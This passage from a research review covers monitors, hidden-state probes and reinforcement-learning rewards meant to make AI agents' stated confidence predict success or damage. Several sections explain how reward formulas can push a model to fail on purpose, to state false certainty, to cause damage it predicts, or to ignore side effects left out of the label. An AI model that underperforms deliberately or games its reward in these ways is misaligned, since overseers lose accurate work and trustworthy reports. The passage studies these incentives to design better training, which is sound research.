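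These thresholds apply to companies that already choose their tasks well. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, made early stopping pay with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They trained small language models to read the last three steps of a coding run and predict failure. If stopping runs avoids a share g of their cost, monitoring costs a share m, and the monitor stops a share r of the runs that would have succeeded, the cost per solved task changes by the factor

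(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

which is below 1 only if g is greater than m + r. With GPT-5.6 Luna on 425 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the factor was 0.955, a saving of 4.5%. The monitor achieved this by stopping six of the 119 failures and three of the 306 successes.

All 425 runs cost $28.44, so the company saved about $1.55 in total and lost three working solutions. If it has more problems of the same kind to solve, the savings would pay for about 17 more solutions. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24% but stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded.

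This study compared the monitor with running every task once to the end, including the hopeless ones, so the monitor gets credit for recognizing hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave that credit to the method that chooses tasks. Neither study accounts for harm the agent might cause. Losing a few successes may be acceptable if stopping an agent early prevents a $1,000 mistake, but the monitor has to predict that mistake rather than failure on the task.

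A company that strictly limits how many successful runs a monitor may stop also needs a lot of data. Ruan and colleagues calculate that the company would need 299 successful test runs, none of them stopped, to show with 95% confidence that the monitor lets at least 99% of successful runs finish. If the monitor let exactly 99% finish, the chance that it would stop none of the 299 would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%.

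### One fatal step

A single action, such as deleting an account that nobody can restore, can ruin a run that was going well. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied the mathematical equivalent in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They took wrong solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and sampled several continuations from many points in each. In some solutions, continuations started before a certain step often reached the right answer, but those started after it almost never did.

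A probe trained to predict whether a solution was right was calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81. But in the larger model, it rated 81% of the wrong solutions with a fatal step at least 50% likely to be right, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that remained recoverable throughout. The probe was nearly as confident about wrong answers to problems the model could hardly ever solve as it was about solutions with a fatal step, so it wasn't simply measuring difficulty. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a late step based on the solution's length.

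Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, applied the same idea to agents. They sampled continuations after each step of household tasks and science experiments, and used the average reward to label the step as successful or failing. Linear probes on Llama 2 7B could predict these labels, which are close to the forecast an agent should give partway through a run. But the average reward also depends on the task, so these probes too need to be tested by comparing runs of the same task.

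Silva and colleagues trained probes to detect, at each step of a coding run, whether the agent's edits had broken a test that passed at the start. This kind of damage is closer to a side effect. The probes detected it with an AUROC of up to 0.75, and detected whether the program passed all its required tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83.

These are again pooled scores, and the labels make the task easier than it sounds. Before the first edit, the agent can't have broken anything, and the program still has the fault the agent is supposed to fix. A probe can therefore do fairly well by detecting whether the agent has edited the code yet. The probes could also predict whether the program would pass its tests up to about 25 steps later, but the median run had only two edits, so the program often stayed the same for many steps. Even a good probe of this kind would detect only damage that somebody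 had written a test for, and the company with the invoicing script has no such test.

### What agreement with a probe would show

Probes applied early in a run seem to detect mostly task difficulty. If an agent's stated confidence at step 3 closely matches a probe's estimates across a thousand runs of different tasks, the match may therefore show only that the agent can estimate how hard its tasks are, not that it can predict how a particular attempt will end.

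Liang and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the last few steps of its own runs and asked for the chance of failure. Its estimates predicted failure about as well as a monitor trained on thousands of past runs. When compared at points where runs had cost about the same, the model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.60 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.64 on SWE-bench Pro, while the monitor's had 0.62 and 0.61. But because there was only one run per task, these figures can't show whether either could tell a bad attempt at a task from a good one.

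In a better test, an agent would attempt each task many times and state its confidence at fixed steps. Researchers would then compare its stated confidence with a probe's estimates, but only among attempts at the same task. They could also subtract the agent's estimate before its first action from its later estimates to see whether the change predicts the outcome. The second agents in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues failed this kind of test, while the untrained agent in Hathidara's household tasks did somewhat better than guessing among attempts at the same task. Neither study compared stated confidence with a probe.

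## Can training make stated confidence predict the final outcome?

Unlike probes and monitors, most agents in these comparisons were not trained on the outcomes of past runs. Reinforcement learning can provide this training. The agent states a probability, and after the run ends, it receives a reward that depends on that probability and the outcome.

### Why a Brier reward favors the true probability

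Let c be the stated confidence and Y the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier reward is

1 − (c − Y)²

This is 1 minus the squared error, so it is strictly proper too. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest at c = p. Here is a check for a true chance of 70%:

| Stated confidence | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Expected reward |
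|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The average reward is rather flat near its peak. A forecast ten percentage points off lowers it by only 0.01, and a forecast one point off lowers it by 0.0001. The reward therefore corrects gross overconfidence well but gives the agent little incentive to get small differences right.

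### Why success needs its own reward

An agent can also get a higher reward by making the outcome easier to predict. With an honest forecast, the expected Brier reward is 1 − p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.79 when p is 70% and 1 when success is impossible, so a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence gets the highest possible reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by also paying for right answers. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

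Y − (c − Y)²

With honest confidence, its expected value is p − p(1 − p) = p², so a better chance of success always pays more.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the balance between the two terms matters. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the Brier term alone, it answered fewer than one question in a thousand correctly. When they kept the reward for right answers but doubled the Brier term, the expected reward for stating confidence honestly became p × (2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model can get more reward on hard questions by failing on purpose. On HotpotQA questions with some of the source texts removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. On one set of math problems, it fell to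 almost zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a similar version of HotpotQA and also tested it on six other question sets.

| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
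| Right answers and Brier term | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The Brier term improved both calibration and ranking with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the calibration improvement came from the reward, since prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. But the RLCR model's calibration error was still seven times as large on unfamiliar question sets as on HotpotQA.

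### Using the outcome of the whole run

Hathidara applied the same idea to agents. At every step, the agent writes an action and its confidence that the run will succeed. When the run ends, its outcome becomes the label for every step.

The first experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B offline on recorded runs of the untrained model in ALFWorld, TextWorld (a set of text adventures) and WebShop. Training rewarded the model for copying the recorded action and for accurate confidence. The table gives pooled AUROC on other recorded runs. The fourth column shows the result for a predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column shows the result for the trained agent's confidence after subtracting what those two variables can explain.

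| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and length only | Trained, with both subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, the step number and output length predicted the outcome better than the agent's trained confidence did. The trained confidence still contained information beyond those two features, since the last column is well above 0.5 and the untrained agent scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on the same test. The WebShop result is the most impressive but also the least certain, because its test data contained only about 20 steps from successful runs.

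The starting point is low partly because the untrained agent often left out the number, and Hathidara counted a missing number as 50%. In one WebShop test, only 8% of the agent's outputs contained a usable number. On the steps where it did state one, its AUROC was already 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. Even before training, the concentration of its token probabilities predicted success better than its stated numbers did, with an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, 0.67 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop.

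Hathidara also compared six reward formulas on WebShop, including one based on absolute error, which rewards false certainty, and one that rewarded only the ranking. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, but AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so these results don't show whether the choice of formula affects it.

### Learning how often it fails

In the live experiments, the agent acted in ALFWorld and learned from its own runs. Training lasted 120 rounds, each with six attempts at each of four tasks, and the reward covered both task success and confidence. Hathidara tried four versions of the confidence reward and tested the results on 128 new tasks. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed near 20%.

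Most of this improvement came from learning the average success rate across steps. Failed runs lasted longer than successful ones, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to a successful run. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and its Brier score improved from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. An agent that stated the average success rate at every step would have scored in the same range.

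An extra term in the reward probably explains why two of the four versions remained overconfident. To keep the agent from always saying 0% or 100%, Hathidara added a small bonus of 0.4 × c(1 − c), which is largest at 50%. The most profitable figure is then no longer p but

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4

When the true chance is 5%, the agent gets the highest reward by stating 18%. The version that combined this bonus with the plain Brier reward stated 16% on average. The two versions that instead rewarded differences from the average confidence for the task stated about 8%, and their ECE was half as large.

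The agent did get better at ranking. Over the first three steps, pooled AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training. An agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format showed no such gain. (Higher confidence did not reliably mean more success within that top group, so a company shouldn't read much into the difference between an agent's highest figures.)

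Training improves the agent's stated confidence from the first step, before the environment has responded to anything. In a small test, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step on all 64 tasks when it always chose the most probable token. After training, pooled AUROC at that step was 0.64 to 0.70. Confidence stated this early could help a company decide which tasks to hand over.

### Telling one attempt from another

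Hathidara had decided in advance to judge the method by within-task AUROC over the first three steps, and none of the four versions met the criterion. This AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterward. On tasks that could be compared directly, all four estimated changes were slightly negative. Each comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks, too few to rule out a modest gain, but none showed evidence of one.

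The reward may explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, lower confidence earns more reward at every step, whatever happened in each attempt. The agent can earn that reward by recognizing the task and stating low confidence. To learn what distinguishes a good attempt, it needs many cases where attempts at the same task have different outcomes, and even then the difference may not be visible in the first three steps.

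In a second live experiment, in TextWorld, the agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26% after training. Its within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a direct comparison (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). But across all suitable tasks, the trained agent scored 0.51, compared with 0.48 before training and 0.52 for an agent trained only on format, all about as good as guessing.

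The agent was retrained in TextWorld, so this experiment does not show that confidence learned on household tasks works in a text adventure, although Hathidara calls it a transfer to a second environment. In live WebShop, the agent succeeded in less than 2% of runs, which gave too few successes to analyze. With a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, pooled AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, but the confidence interval for the change included zero.

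### Training a model to state a probe's estimate

A model could learn to report what a probe finds in its activations instead of learning from raw outcomes. Sarfati and colleagues proposed this for news forecasts and asked whether such training might degrade the signal the probe reads.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested this kind of training on factual questions. They trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations just before its answer, then had the model answer each training question 20 times. They replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's estimate. In one response, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence, which the researchers changed to 66%. A second model discarded responses whose wording no longer fit the new number, such as "definitely true"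 next to 35%. The researchers then trained the base version of the model on the remaining responses.

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.18 to 0.02 on questions like those in training, and from 0.54 to 0.11 on three other question sets. The new model needs no probe when it answers, so a user who sees only its text can benefit from the better calibration.

The probe's estimates mostly reflected which questions the model could answer. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question was only 0.65. Giving all answers to a question their average estimate worked slightly better, with an ECE of 0.10 on the other question sets. This is close to what Hathidara found for agents. If a probe on an agent mainly detects hard tasks, and the agent learns to repeat the probe's estimates, its stated confidence will also mainly reflect task difficulty.

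Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, also feed such an estimate back into training, but their model never states a confidence. Their method, IPoET, uses a second model of the same size as an estimator, which reads the answer and the reasoning and predicts whether the answer is right. The first model earns

Y − (s − Y)²

where s is the estimator's prediction. It therefore learns to reason in a way that makes its mistakes easier to predict. The researchers then update the estimator on the new answers and repeat the process. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on HotpotQA.

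| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model, trained with RLCR | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Estimator, ordinary training | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Estimator, IPoET | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Most of the advantage over stated confidence comes from having an estimator at all. This conflicts with Damani and colleagues' finding that stated confidence trained with RLCR beat separately trained classifiers on new question sets. Xu and colleagues suspect that those classifiers were trained for too long. When they kept training their own estimator, its Brier score on new question sets worsened from 0.18 to 0.26.

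Having models write their confidence as text may limit its precision. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated the effective number of confidence values a model uses as 1 / Σ (share of each value)². A model that gives 90% half the time and 95% the other half uses two. This number stayed below ten even for models trained with calibration rewards, so many right and wrong answers received the same confidence. Their alternative reserves two tokens for "high" and "low" and uses the probability of the first relative to the second as the confidence. This measure can take any value and is easier to train, but users need access to token probabilities to read it.

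### What happens without examples of failure

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that a preregistered attempt to train a model to state its confidence failed. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and converted the number of correct answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Training on these targets was meant to teach the model to state in one attempt the confidence that would otherwise take ten attempts to estimate.

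Under the plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false facts. But nearly all of those questions had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to give 95% for everything. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy from 57% to 50%, and the plan required Cacioli to stop.

He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which he had not planned to do. AUROC rose to 0.77, while a model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. The model trained on the real targets still almost always stated one of two confidence levels. It stated 5% on about half of the test questions and was right on 22% of them, and it stated 95% on nearly all the rest and was right on 77%. Its overall accuracy stayed at 50%.

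The name "self-consistency" is misleading because the target measures how often the model's answers are correct, which requires an answer key, rather than how often they agree. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent but receive a target of 5%. The experiment is therefore another case of learning from outcomes. If a developer trains an agent's confidence only on successful runs, the agent will learn to expect success.

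### Damage that the label leaves out

Suppose the agent with forty accounts to delete has a 97% chance of passing the company's check and a 42% chance of deleting all forty without breaking a script. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 41%.

If the training label records only the result of the check, an agent that states 41% earns 0.31 less expected reward than one that states 97%. Training would teach the agent to ignore the invoices, even if the prompt asked about everything that could go wrong, and more runs would reinforce this.

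The developer could ask the agent for a second number q, the chance of damage, and score it against H, which is 1 if damage occurs in a simulated company and 0 if it doesn't. The reward 1 − (q − H)² would not be enough by itself, because an agent could earn the full reward by causing damage and predicting it with certainty. The developer has to add a separate penalty for damage, just as it has to reward right answers separately.

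A reward based on squared error barely penalizes an agent for understating a rare risk. If the true risk is 2.2% and the agent states 0.1%, its average reward falls by only about 0.0004, although an error of this size can change whether deleting an account makes sense. With a reward based on log loss, the same error would lower the average by about 0.05, but such a reward can again encourage the agent to give wrong answers. In tests by Tan and colleagues, adding the unscaled log loss to the reward for right answers cut accuracy on the hard HotpotQA questions from 21% to 2%. A scaled-down version did not cause this drop, though in theory it avoids the problem only when the chance of success is above about 0.5%.

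The agent would also need to see damage during training. At a risk of 2.2% per deletion, about one deletion in 45 causes damage, and an agent that never sees any can get the full reward by always stating a risk of zero.

### Unfamiliar environments and larger models

Hathidara tested each agent in the environment it was trained in. An agent that has learned to state 10% because it usually fails at household tasks may well be too pessimistic in an environment where it usually succeeds. Nobody seems to have tested this by moving a trained agent to a new environment. Results on single answers suggest that calibration would get worse, since ECE was several times higher on new question sets than on familiar ones in the studies by Damani and colleagues and Xi and colleagues.

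None of this evidence comes from large frontier models, either. The models that learned to state their confidence about factual questions and household tasks had at most 14 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues measured four commercial models without training them: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.67 on HotpotQA and 0.56 to 0.69 on math problems, which left plenty of room for improvement. But these are smaller commercial models, and the test covered single answers. Developers may already train their largest models this way without publishing the results.

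A stronger agent might not learn more about its individual attempts. If it succeeds at most tasks, all six attempts in a group will often succeed, and it will again learn only that the task was easy.
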